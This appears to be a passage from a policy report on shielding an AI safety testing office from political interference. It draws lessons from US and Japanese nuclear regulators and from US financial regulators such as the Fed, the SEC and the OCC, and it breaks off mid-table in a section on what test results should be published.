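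Required qualifications can keep out an unqualified loyalist. After the government's failures during Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the federal disaster agency to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. For an AI body, requiring technical experience would favor industry insiders, because many people who know frontier models well have worked for one of the few companies that make them. A strict ban on recent industry employment would have excluded Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department dropped after four days. Lewis's results suggest that the law should require experience in running public programs and let the director hire technical experts. Courts could strike down very narrow requirements, because Congress may not use them to pick the person itself.

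A fixed term remains lawful if the president can end it early. Roberts noted that James Madison proposed such an arrangement for a Treasury official in 1789. The term creates an expectation that the head will serve it out, so replacing the head halfway through is conspicuous. For decades that expectation gave heads considerable protection. Gorsuch pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission had been largely independent in practice, even though its statute had no for-cause protection. That independence rested on custom, which may not survive the Court's ruling. A term can also make a head eager to please as it runs out, unless the law forbids reappointment.

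Limits on acting heads stop a president from avoiding the Senate indefinitely. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally allows an acting official to fill a Senate-confirmed post for 210 days, with extensions while a nomination is pending. It does not cover posts like the Center's directorship, which need no Senate vote. A law could make a career deputy the acting head automatically, although a president might argue that he must be free to choose someone else. If a time limit expires before the Senate acts, the body may have no one who can lawfully sign a hold.

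With a commission, Congress can add requirements for party balance, quorums and supermajority votes. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and that a supermajority requirement can force the president's party to win over a member of the minority. For example, if a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and a hold needs four votes, those three cannot use a hold to punish a company on their own. Firing the other two members would not help the president, because only three votes would remain.

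The same four-vote rule for holding a model lets a president who wants no holds fire two members and leave the commission unable to stop any model, however dangerous. If the law instead required four votes to approve a release, an empty seat could keep every new model off the market. Congress has to decide which error worries it more and say in the law what happens when the commission cannot act. These rules also slow the commission down, which matters when a model is about to be released.

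A party-balance rule alone offers little protection. Sotomayor observed that a president can defeat it by firing every member of the other party, and the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, when the Court ruled. The president could then fill the empty seats with sympathetic independents. A future president might also challenge the rule itself, because it restricts whom he may appoint.

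Finally, Congress can require a president who dismisses the head to notify it and explain why. A similar law requires 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, for the removal of inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and fire them again.

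A waiting period may now be open to challenge because it delays a removal. Requiring the president to send Congress the reasons on the day of the dismissal would be safer, and it would commit the president to an explanation that Congress could compare with later evidence. Congress received no such explanation when Burns lost his job.

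## How nuclear safety regulators are insulated

The design of nuclear regulators starts from the principle that an organization that promotes a technology should not also judge its safety, because a bad safety finding would make the technology harder to promote. Regulators have long relied on this principle as well as on rules about dismissal.

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, requires each member country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The country must also keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It can comply without creating a separate agency, so how independent the regulator must be depends largely on how "effectively" is interpreted.

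### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened the way for commercial nuclear power and, according to the NRC's *History*, told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. Two years later the commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), doubted there was enough evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit could run safely. The commission let construction begin anyway and at first refused to publish the committee's letter expressing those doubts. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring the commission to make the committee's reports on reactor applications public.

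Criticism of the double role continued, and on October 11, 1974, President Ford signed a law that split the commission in two. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor agencies, write that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in January 1975. Research and development went to another agency, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve five-year terms, with one ending each year, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president chooses the chair but normally must wait for vacancies to change the majority. The law also lets the president remove commissioners only for cause, a protection three Democratic senators invoked in *Murray, Whitehouse, Heinrich Statement on Trump Firing NRC Commissioner Hanson*.

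The companies that the NRC regulates pay for most of its work. According to *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025), the agency must recover its budget through fees as far as practicable, with some exceptions. Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend, so the fees save taxpayers money but don't free the agency from budget politics.

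Other safeguards apply to individual decisions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety, and people a license would affect can contest it at a hearing. Staff who disagree with a technical judgment can file a formal dissent. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes two procedures, one for positions under review and one for positions the agency has adopted. Staff use them at most about ten times a year.

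### The case that the NRC was too cautious

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It says the NRC has held back nuclear power. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorized 133 reactors that were later completed. Of those the NRC has authorized since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order argues that the agency tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks and ignored the downsides of doing so, including pollution from other sources of energy. It also criticizes the NRC for charging applicants by the hour, which means longer reviews bring in more fees.

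Licensing was slow and expensive. The NRC took almost four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design approval, and the NRC then took about three and a half years to review it. The agency also wrote many of its rules for large conventional plants. They can require fences that make little sense around a buried reactor, or more operators than a cluster of small reactors needs.

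But licensing explains only part of the decline in construction. The Vogtle reactors began commercial operation more than 11 years after they got their licenses, and their cost had more than doubled to over $30 billion. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, also blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. Higher hourly charges to one applicant mostly reduce the annual fees that other companies pay, which weakens the complaint about fees. The NRC was also already getting faster. It approved a second NuScale design in May 2025 after less than two years.

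The order required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. A cap on hourly fees would enforce the deadlines. The NRC also had to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18. The order further required the agency to cut staff and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

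Much of this is legitimate policy, and some of it came from Congress. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The order's treatment of radiation is more troubling. The NRC has long assumed that any dose, however small, adds to cancer risk in proportion to its size. Scientists disagree about whether very low doses cause harm, but that is a factual question, not a policy choice. The order instructed the NRC to "reconsider" the assumption while also declaring it flawed, so the agency's scientists could tell what answer the president expected.

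### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

Three weeks later, on Friday, June 13, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, to end his appointment immediately (Behr, 2025, *White House fires NRC commissioner*). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Hanson, whose term ran until 2029, said he had been fired "without cause". He had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. The president's team later said that organizations work better when "leaders are rowing in the same direction".

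Supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional organization, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay the expansion the president wanted. Investors in a reactor need to trust that its license will survive the next election. If one president can fire commissioners for being too cautious, a successor can more easily fire them for being too permissive.

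Democrats had held three of the five seats when Trump took office. None of their terms was due to end before mid-2027, so dismissing Hanson let Trump change the majority well over a year early. In December 2025, two new Republicans, Ho Nieh and Doug Weaver, joined David Wright, a Republican whom the Senate had reconfirmed in July. Trump made Nieh chair the next month. Two Democrats remained, so the commission still met the party-balance rule. But they had told a Senate committee in September that they could be fired at any time if they crossed the president. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has since made that fear well founded, because the NRC writes binding rules and licenses companies.

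Annie Caputo, a Republican who had long wanted to relax rules she thought excessive, also left, publicly citing family reasons. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, gives a different account based on unnamed sources. The president's personnel director reportedly made clear at a White House meeting that the energy secretary was in charge of the NRC, and Caputo was furious afterwards. If the account is accurate, the head of the department that promotes nuclear power had gained authority over the regulator without any change in the law that separated them.

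### Pressure on the staff

Camacho describes a steering committee at the NRC that recommends changes to the agency and proposes regulatory reforms. Its members include Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the Energy Department. According to records that ProPublica reviewed, Cohen told Energy Department officials at a meeting in Idaho in summer 2025, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

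Another remark attributed to Cohen is disputed. Wright, who chaired the NRC at the time, testified that Cohen had expected the agency to "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy and Defense Departments had already tested. Wright said he refused. Someone familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed simultaneous reviews. Guidance the NRC issued in January 2026 is closer to the second account. It lets NRC staff observe the other departments' work and ask questions early, so they can later review the same design faster.

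Valar Atomics and two other reactor developers sued to remove their reactors from the NRC's authority. Lawyers watching the case had expected the courts to dismiss it quickly, but ProPublica found that Trump appointees pushed for a settlement and the career lawyer handling the case left. ProPublica's sources said Cohen had also handed out Valar hats at the NRC until ethics officials warned him. A settlement can be sensible, and the hats may have been carelessness, but both would make other developers wonder whether the agency was treating them equally.

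Officials who spoke anonymously said staff now hesitate to raise concerns that the industry or the White House would dislike. Scott Morris, who retired as the NRC's second-ranking career operations official, is a more persuasive witness because he spoke under his own name, voted for Trump twice and broadly supports deregulation. He warned that political operatives had become senior enough to influence decisions significantly. The White House denies one claim about its role, that it sent lawyers from the president's office to work on the new rules.

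The loss of staff is easier to measure. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), found a net loss of about 500 employees from July 2024 to June 2026. Most of those who left had retired voluntarily. Political pressure may still have contributed, since unhappy experts who can retire have little reason to wait to be dismissed. But GAO also found longstanding difficulty hiring and keeping staff, and competition from industry.

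In March 2026 the NRC shortened its dissent procedures. Objections to a position under review had typically taken 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. For established positions, the target fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Congress had asked for delays in proportion to the safety issue at stake, and the NRC now screens each dissent for its importance. Staff who handle a dissent will work on nothing else until they finish. These changes are reasonable if managers want to hear objections, but they do little to help engineers who are afraid to dissent.

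### The rules in late 2026

In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about the overhaul of its rules, in which they counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, plus 71 guidance documents. Their letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) asked for every formal staff dissent about the overhaul, along with management's replies. Congress can learn more about staff disagreement from such records than from asking the NRC's chair.

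The order's deadline for the revision passed on November 23. Nieh had already said in Murphy's (2026) *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that final rules would keep coming out well into 2027. In July the NRC proposed to drop its requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and use fixed thresholds instead. It has already approved a reduced inspection program, citing the industry's good safety performance. Staff had recommended changes that could cut direct inspection hours by 38%, and by about half for security, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026).

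White House review, which a February 2025 order extended to independent agencies, has made rulemaking less open. The public does not see a draft rule until the agency and the White House agree on it, and the NRC told Camacho that the president decides if they can't. Review has also caused delays. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still at the White House the following February. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports many of the reforms, complained that the administration was adding this hurdle while shortening the time for experts and industry to comment.

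Some legal safeguards have limited what the president could do. The order could shrink the ACRS only to the minimum its statute requires. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the NRC announced a rule focusing the committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee survives, but someone must now decide which reactors are novel enough for it to examine.

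The order had also told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed. After receiving 136 public comments, the agency finished a more cautious rule in October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that applicants may use the departments' test data but must still meet every NRC requirement and identify differences that could affect safety.

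Nieh denies that the NRC has lost its independence. He told Murphy that the agency follows the administration's general policies but makes its own regulatory decisions, and that it would take longer than 18 months if safety required. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that the president's orders had compromised the NRC's political independence.

There is strong evidence of political direction over the NRC's rules, leadership and staffing, but much less that anyone has changed a technical finding about a particular reactor. Years without an accident would not settle whether this has happened, because serious accidents are rare even under mediocre regulation.

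### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s. Article 8 of the convention requires countries to separate the regulator's functions from those of bodies that promote nuclear power, but it did not prevent this arrangement. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

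An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator was not independent of the ministry or the industry. Officials had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a total loss of power at the plant, but had not made TEPCO fix the problem. Regulators had also told companies that they did not need to plan for a long power failure, then asked the companies to write the justification for that decision.

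In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry but legally independent in its decisions. The prime minister appoints its five members with the consent of both houses of parliament. To weaken staff loyalty to their former ministry, the law generally bars them from returning to organizations that promote nuclear power.

The new authority used its independence in November 2024, when it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. But politicians can still influence the authority when members' terms end. In 2014 the government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose strict reviews had angered the industry, and one of the new members had received money from nuclear companies. Critics also call the authority slow, as they do the American regulator. Only 14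 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted by the end of 2025, though this is partly due to lawsuits, local opposition and permanent closures.

Moving Japan's regulator might not have prevented the accident. The old regulator also lacked expertise, and the parliamentary commission warned that renaming institutions or replacing people would not be enough.

### Lessons for an AI testing unit

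Like Japan's old regulator, the US Center belongs to a department that promotes the industry the Center examines. The Center has much less power than the Japanese regulator had, so the conflict of interest does less damage for now. If Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to impose holds, as the current bills would, the same secretary would be responsible for both selling American AI abroad and stopping unsafe models.

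Moving the Center to the NSA or the Pentagon would create a different conflict of interest. Article 8 requires the regulator to be separate from organizations that use nuclear energy as well as those that promote it. Military and intelligence agencies want powerful AI models for their own work, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use the company's models. A testing unit could use these agencies' classified information and borrow their staff without letting the agencies decide its findings.

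A statutory committee of outside experts would work well for AI safety too. Its members could examine a test before the Center's head approves the result, and the law could require them to publish their advice with dangerous details removed. The difficulty, as with choosing a head, would be finding experts without ties to the developers.

A dissent procedure would take few resources to set up, but it would have to be faster than the NRC's. A voluntary review of a frontier model is allowed 30 days, or about 21 working days, and even the NRC's new procedure could take that long. An AI testing unit could instead attach a short written dissent to the finding and send both to whoever decides on the model's release.

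The greatest difference is that nuclear technology is more mature than AI. The NRC compares most applications with detailed written standards and has decades of experience with similar reactors. If a manager overrules an engineer, other experts can often identify the standard that the manager ignored. AI testers are still working out which tests predict real harm, so a politically convenient judgment could pass for an ordinary scientific disagreement. Models also change much faster than reactors, and many are replaced in less than the 18 months that the White House considers quick for a reactor review.

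Fee funding would also be riskier for an AI safety body than for the NRC. The NRC collects fees from the owners of more than 90 operating reactors and from many other license holders. Only about half a dozen companies make frontier models in the United States, so each would supply a large share of the budget. If the fees were voluntary, one company could put the testers' jobs at risk by withdrawing. A compulsory fee, set by Congress and unrelated to test results, would reduce that risk.

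## How financial regulators are insulated

Several US financial regulators already fund themselves without an annual vote in Congress, but the protections for their leaders differ widely. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets interest rates and supervises many banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the stock market. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks.

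| | Federal Reserve Board | SEC | OCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Seven governors | Five commissioners | One Comptroller |
| Length of term | 14 years, staggered | Five years, staggered | Five years |
| Limit on party members | None | Three of the five | None |
| Source of money | Its own investments and services | Congress, year by year | Fees from banks |
| Dismissal by the president | Only for cause | At will | At will, with reasons sent to the Senate |

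### The Federal Reserve's terms, regional banks and income

One Federal Reserve governor's term ends every two years. A president who had to wait for terms to expire would fill two seats in four years and would not appoint a majority until his eighth year. In practice governors often leave early, which makes Senate confirmation important. After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Irwin expected the new Senate to block any nominee it considered too close to the administration (*Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, 2026).

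Since *Trump v. Cook*, a president cannot create vacancies by firing Federal Reserve governors at will, but he can still look for cause to remove them. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026) reported in October that Trump had called Cook to a White House hearing on November 5. Her lawyer replied that she had "no legal obligation" to attend, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

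The 12 regional banks make it harder for a president's allies to set interest rates by themselves. Each is owned by the commercial banks in its region, and its own directors choose its head. Five of the regional heads vote on interest rates alongside the seven governors, so four governors loyal to the president would need three more votes. But the board must approve each regional head, so a president who controlled the board for long enough could gradually change the whole committee.

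The Fed earns interest on the bonds it holds and charges banks for services such as payment processing. It pays its costs from this income and normally sends the rest to the Treasury. The Supreme Court cited this "budget free of congressional control" as one way the Fed stands apart from ordinary politics. From 2022 the Fed paid out more interest than it earned and ran up losses of more than $200 billion, yet it never had to ask Congress for money. The disadvantage is that nobody outside the Fed has to approve its spending. Critics point to the renovation of its headquarters, whose cost rose to about $2.5 billion.

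Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a similar arrangement in 2010, letting it draw money from the Fed up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Congress nearly halved the limit a few months later. Funding outside the annual budget gives little protection against a director who wants to shrink the office, and Congress can still reduce that funding by changing the law.

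An AI safety body would resemble the Fed's bank examiners more than its interest-rate committee, and the examiners' independence is less secure. The Supreme Court justified the governors' protection by the history of monetary policy (the control of interest rates and the money supply). The law firm Jones Day (2026) considers it an open question how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors keep that protection.

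### A commission that depends on Congress for money

The SEC collects fees on stock trades that roughly cover its costs, but it can spend only what Congress votes each year, and Congress can attach conditions to the money. Since late 2015, for example, legislators have used spending bills to stop the SEC from requiring companies to disclose their political donations. Supporters of annual funding would call this democratic control, since an elected Congress decided the issue in public. The same power over an AI safety body's budget would let legislators stop it from testing for a particular danger.

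The party limit has not kept the SEC balanced either. The last Democratic commissioner left in January 2026, leaving three Republicans who could run the agency by themselves.

### The Comptroller's firewall

The OCC is the closest financial model for the US Center because it also sits inside a cabinet department. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the Comptroller works "under the general direction of the Secretary of the Treasury". But the Secretary "may not delay or prevent the issuance of any rule" by the Comptroller. The Secretary also "may not intervene in any matter or proceeding before the Comptroller of the Currency", including enforcement actions, unless another law specifically allows it.

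This kind of law, called a statutory firewall, lets a minister set general policy but bars him from intervening in particular cases. The Treasury Secretary may ask the Comptroller to pay more attention to cyberattacks on banks, but not to drop a case against one bank or approve another's application. If he tries, she can refuse and cite the statute, and her staff can do the same if she gives in.

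Congress built this protection in stages. In 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, it put a new regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), inside the Treasury. In 1994 it gave the Comptroller the same authority over his cases that the OTS director had over his, and barred the Treasury Secretary from blocking the Comptroller's rules. When Congress abolished the OTS in 2010, it wrote the ban on intervention into the Comptroller's statute.

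The firewall has gaps. The section sets no penalty for a Secretary who ignores it and does not require the two offices to record their conversations. "General direction" can also become intervention when a policy affects only one bank. A larger gap is that the Secretary cannot legally intervene in the Comptroller's cases but appoints the deputy who decides them when there is no Comptroller. In May 2021 Secretary Janet Yellen chose Michael Hsu for that post, and he ran the OCC until February 2025 without Senate confirmation.

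### Whether the firewall binds the president

The ban applies to the Secretary but not to the president, who may dismiss the Comptroller at any time "upon reasons to be communicated by him to the Senate". The statute does not require the reasons to be good ones. An 1863 law required the Senate's consent to remove a Comptroller, but Congress dropped the requirement a year later.

Executive Order 14215 also covers the OCC, so the president's staff can delay the OCC's major draft rules, even though the Treasury Secretary may not.

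World Liberty Financial's 2026 application for a national trust bank charter exposed this weakness. President Trump and his three sons co-founded the cryptocurrency company, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Greenlights World Liberty Financial Bank Charter*. It wanted the bank to issue USD1, a digital token backed by dollars. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the decision belonged to "a regulator that serves at the pleasure of the President", as quoted in American Banker's *Conflict of interest concerns cloud Trump firm's banking bid*. She asked Comptroller Jonathan Gould to wait until Trump had sold his stake. American Banker's *OCC won't delay World Liberty Financial charter review* reported that Gould refused, citing his duty under the law.

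On August 14, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave preliminary approval to a bank planned by World Liberty, a crypto venture linked to Trump. *Trump-linked World Liberty crypto venture gets preliminary approval from currency comptroller* (Sinkewicz, 2026) noted that the bank still had important hurdles to clear before it could open. A campaigner quoted by Banking Dive argued that the OCC had never been able to say no.

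It is hard to tell from the OCC's decision on World Liberty's application whether fear of dismissal influenced the Comptroller. Ledger Insights pointed out that the OCC had approved trust charters for numerous digital asset firms since late 2025, including Ripple and Paxos, and that its letter showed discomfort with this application. If World Liberty met the same standards as those firms, rejecting it because of its owners would also have been unequal treatment. But even an honest Comptroller could not prove that fear of dismissal had played no part. The firewall between the OCC and the Treasury Secretary did not help, because it was the president who had the conflict of interest.

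*Trump v. Slaughter* probably leaves the firewall standing, because the president can already remove the Comptroller at will. The dissent cited a 1790 commission whose members Alexander Hamilton had called "distinct and Independant Officers". Chief Justice Roberts replied for the Court that Hamilton meant independent of the Treasury, not of the president. That reply gives some support to the idea that Congress can keep a cabinet member out of an office's decisions as long as the president can still control the office. The Court has not ruled on this, and a future president might argue that he is entitled to supervise the office through any deputy he likes.

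### A firewall for an AI office

Congress could put similar words into a law on the Center. The law could let the Commerce Secretary keep setting priorities, such as more work on biological risks, but forbid him to change or delay a test result or to intervene in a decision about a particular model. This would deal with the conflict between promoting American AI and judging it, at least for the Secretary.

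A firewall around the Center would not have prevented the June 2026 hold on Anthropic's models, because the Commerce Department used its own export-control powers and did not need the Center's agreement. The law would also have to move the power to impose holds, at least for safety reasons, from the Secretary to the protected office. The SAFE AI Act outline instead lets the Secretary block a release himself.

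The OCC can also resist pressure because it has its own income, examiners and lawyers. The Center gets its budget and staff through the department, so a Secretary who could not interfere with a finding could still leave the tester's post vacant. Drafters would need to protect the office's budget and hiring, and let a career deputy take over during a vacancy.

Tax law offers a stronger model for limiting pressure from the White House. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. A similar law could cover requests that an AI safety body change a test result or punish a particular developer. After *Slaughter*, courts might not enforce it against the president when that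 body exercises executive power. The law would be easier to defend in court when applied to his aides, who have no constitutional power of their own, although they could claim to be passing on his orders.

A firewall would let the Commerce Secretary disclaim responsibility for a bad decision, but it would reduce accountability less than an independent commission would, because the president could still dismiss the body's head. The firewall would mainly force the president to intervene personally, which would make the interference easier to trace.

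### Does independence improve results?

Economists have studied the effects of regulatory independence most thoroughly for central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) ranked 16 rich countries by the legal and political independence of their central banks and compared their average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, had inflation of about 3% a year. Spain and New Zealand, near the bottom of the ranking, had about 8%. Countries with more independent banks did not tend to have slower growth or higher unemployment.

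Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) compared up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better guide to independence, since a governor with a long legal term might still lose the job whenever the government changed. Anyone judging an AI safety body should therefore look at how long its heads actually last, as the Center lost two directors in about three months.

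These comparisons do not prove that independence lowers inflation. Germans remembered the ruinous inflation of the 1920s and might have voted for stable prices under any kind of central bank. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation can produce both an independent bank and low inflation. Other economists found that the link in such data mostly disappeared once they accounted for differences such as political instability and openness to trade.

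Sudden reforms provide better evidence. In May 1997 Britain's new Labour government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Within weeks, investors' long-term inflation expectations, judging by government bond prices, fell by roughly half a percentage point. Little else had changed in that time, although investors may also have felt reassured that the government would be cautious in general.

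Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, tried to measure the effect of political pressure on the Fed. He used presidential archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Many contacts are innocent, so Drechsel used a documented case to identify those that involved pressure. Before the 1972 election, Nixon repeatedly pushed Fed chair Arthur Burns to lower interest rates, and the White House tapes recorded some of their conversations. Drechsel put the contact data into a statistical model with prices, interest rates and output, and assumed that pressure was the main reason contacts surged in that period.

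Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise the price level by about 7% to 8% over a decade, without any lasting gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one episode, and Nixon also imposed price controls and ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971. The episode is still relevant to an AI safety body because Nixon applied this pressure without dismissing anyone, so protection from removal would not have stopped his phone calls. Drechsel could study these contacts only because presidents' staff kept records of their meetings, and Congress could require an AI safety body to log such contacts too.

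### Lincoln Savings and the five senators

Financial regulators also face pressure from people other than presidents. In 1984 a company run by Charles Keating bought Lincoln Savings, a California thrift (a bank that mainly takes savings and makes home loans). Lincoln moved into risky land deals and securities, and its assets grew from $1.1 billion to $5.5 billion in four years. Because the government insured its deposits, taxpayers would bear most of the losses if these investments failed.

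Examiners from San Francisco found that Lincoln Savings and Loan had exceeded a limit on risky investments by more than $600 million. In April 1987 four US senators met Edwin Gray, who chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which oversaw the examiners. A week later the four and a fifth senator met the San Francisco officials. Charles Keating, who controlled Lincoln, had raised about $1.3 million for the five senators' campaigns and political causes. The senators had some reason to listen to Keating, since a partner at Lincoln's accounting firm had written that the examination was unusually long and hostile. The partner later took a highly paid job with Keating.

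In May the San Francisco office recommended that the government seize Lincoln. Gray's term ended the next month, and his successor, Danny Wall, was friendlier to Keating. In 1988 the board took the case away from San Francisco and started a new examination from Washington. The government seized Lincoln in April 1989, at an eventual cost to the public of about $3.4 billion. More than 20,000 people had bought uninsured bonds in Keating's company, many at Lincoln's branches, and the bonds became nearly worthless.

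The two-year delay added to the losses, because Lincoln kept making bad investments and selling bonds. Nobody can say exactly how much it added, or how much of the delay was due to the senators, since Wall had his own doubts about the San Francisco examiners. In 1991 the Senate's ethics committee reprimanded Alan Cranston and criticized the other four less severely.

The case gives some support to the Supreme Court majority's claim that agencies independent of the president often become more obedient to Congress. The Bank Board was an independent agency whose members had fixed terms, but this did not protect the examiners from senators. The Comptroller's firewall would not have protected them either, because it restricts only the Treasury Secretary. An AI safety body could face similar calls from legislators whose states depend on a developer's data centers.

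### Independent but close to the industry

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was protected from Treasury interference and had an income outside the annual budget, yet it became one of the weakest regulators of the 2008 financial crisis. It was funded by fees from the thrifts it regulated, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. A thrift that disliked the OTS could often switch to another regulator and take its fees with it. The OTS found hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual but took little forceful action until shortly before the bank failed in September 2008, which was the largest bank failure in US history.

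The OTS actively helped another thrift, IndyMac, meet its capital standard. In May 2008 Darrel Dochow, an OTS regional director, let IndyMac count $18 million it had just received as if it had arrived in March, which kept the thrift officially "well capitalized" at the end of that quarter. IndyMac failed in July, costing the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. Dochow had also been a senior official in Washington when the Bank Board took Lincoln's case away from its San Francisco regulators. Neither episode required an order from a president or a Treasury Secretary.

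Fed examiners were slow to act before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open warnings from them when it failed, but a Fed review concluded that they had not pressed it hard enough to fix the problems. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the regional Fed bank that supervised it. Such directors may not take part in supervision, and the review did not find that he had influenced it, but the arrangement still looked like a conflict of interest.

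These failures concern a different job from controlling inflation, so they do not invalidate the evidence about inflation. Companies have strong reasons to lobby an examiner who can restrict them individually, and the public rarely sees what the examiner decides. AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby, and fewer rivals would compete with them for the regulator's attention. If Congress funds an AI safety body through compulsory fees, it should also prevent developers from switching to another regulator.

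### Why interest rates are easier to delegate

The Fed aims for inflation of 2% a year, and the government publishes the actual figure every month. When inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, anyone could see from public data that the Fed had missed its target. Congress also requires the Fed to pursue high employment, which can conflict with stable prices, but the public can check employment figures too.

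There is also a well-understood reason to keep politicians from setting interest rates. Lower rates can create jobs before an election, while much of the inflation arrives afterwards. If workers and businesses expect this, workers demand higher wages and businesses raise prices in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. A government can therefore do better by giving up control of rates, provided people believe it will not take that control back.

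Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed tests for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). Among other things, society should have settled what it wants, legislators should be able to state the goal clearly, and the agency should not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses. Monetary policy passes reasonably well, although higher interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers.

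AI safety does much worse on these tests. People disagree about how much risk to accept, no monthly figure shows how safe frontier models are, and holding back a model shifts business from one company to its competitors. If a safety body stops a model and no disaster follows, the public cannot tell whether it prevented one or delayed a harmless product. Politicians face a similar temptation, though, because the benefits of an early release come quickly, while the harm may appear under a later government.

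Testing a model is easier to delegate than imposing a hold, because testing leaves elected leaders to decide how much risk is acceptable. A safety test would still be a less reliable target than an inflation target, because developers who know what the test requires can train their models to pass it without making them safer.

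## What to publish and what may stay secret

Congress can require a president to act openly even where it cannot stop him from dismissing the head of a safety body. Publication rules work best when they set in advance what must be published and when, because outsiders can then see that a document is late or missing. No such rule applies to US tests of frontier models. Under Executive Order 14409, agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything.

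In June, officials reportedly told the Center to stop publishing its reviews. Since then, the only model assessments on NIST's list of the Center's work have covered Chinese models, two from Z.ai and one from Moonshot AI. If the Center had to report on every model above a set threshold, officials could not choose which companies' results reach the public.

### A procedure in five steps

| Step | Interference it would expose | Main cost |
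|---|---|---|
| Before testing, publish the methods and thresholds | Someone moves the pass mark after seeing a score | Developers can prepare for the test |
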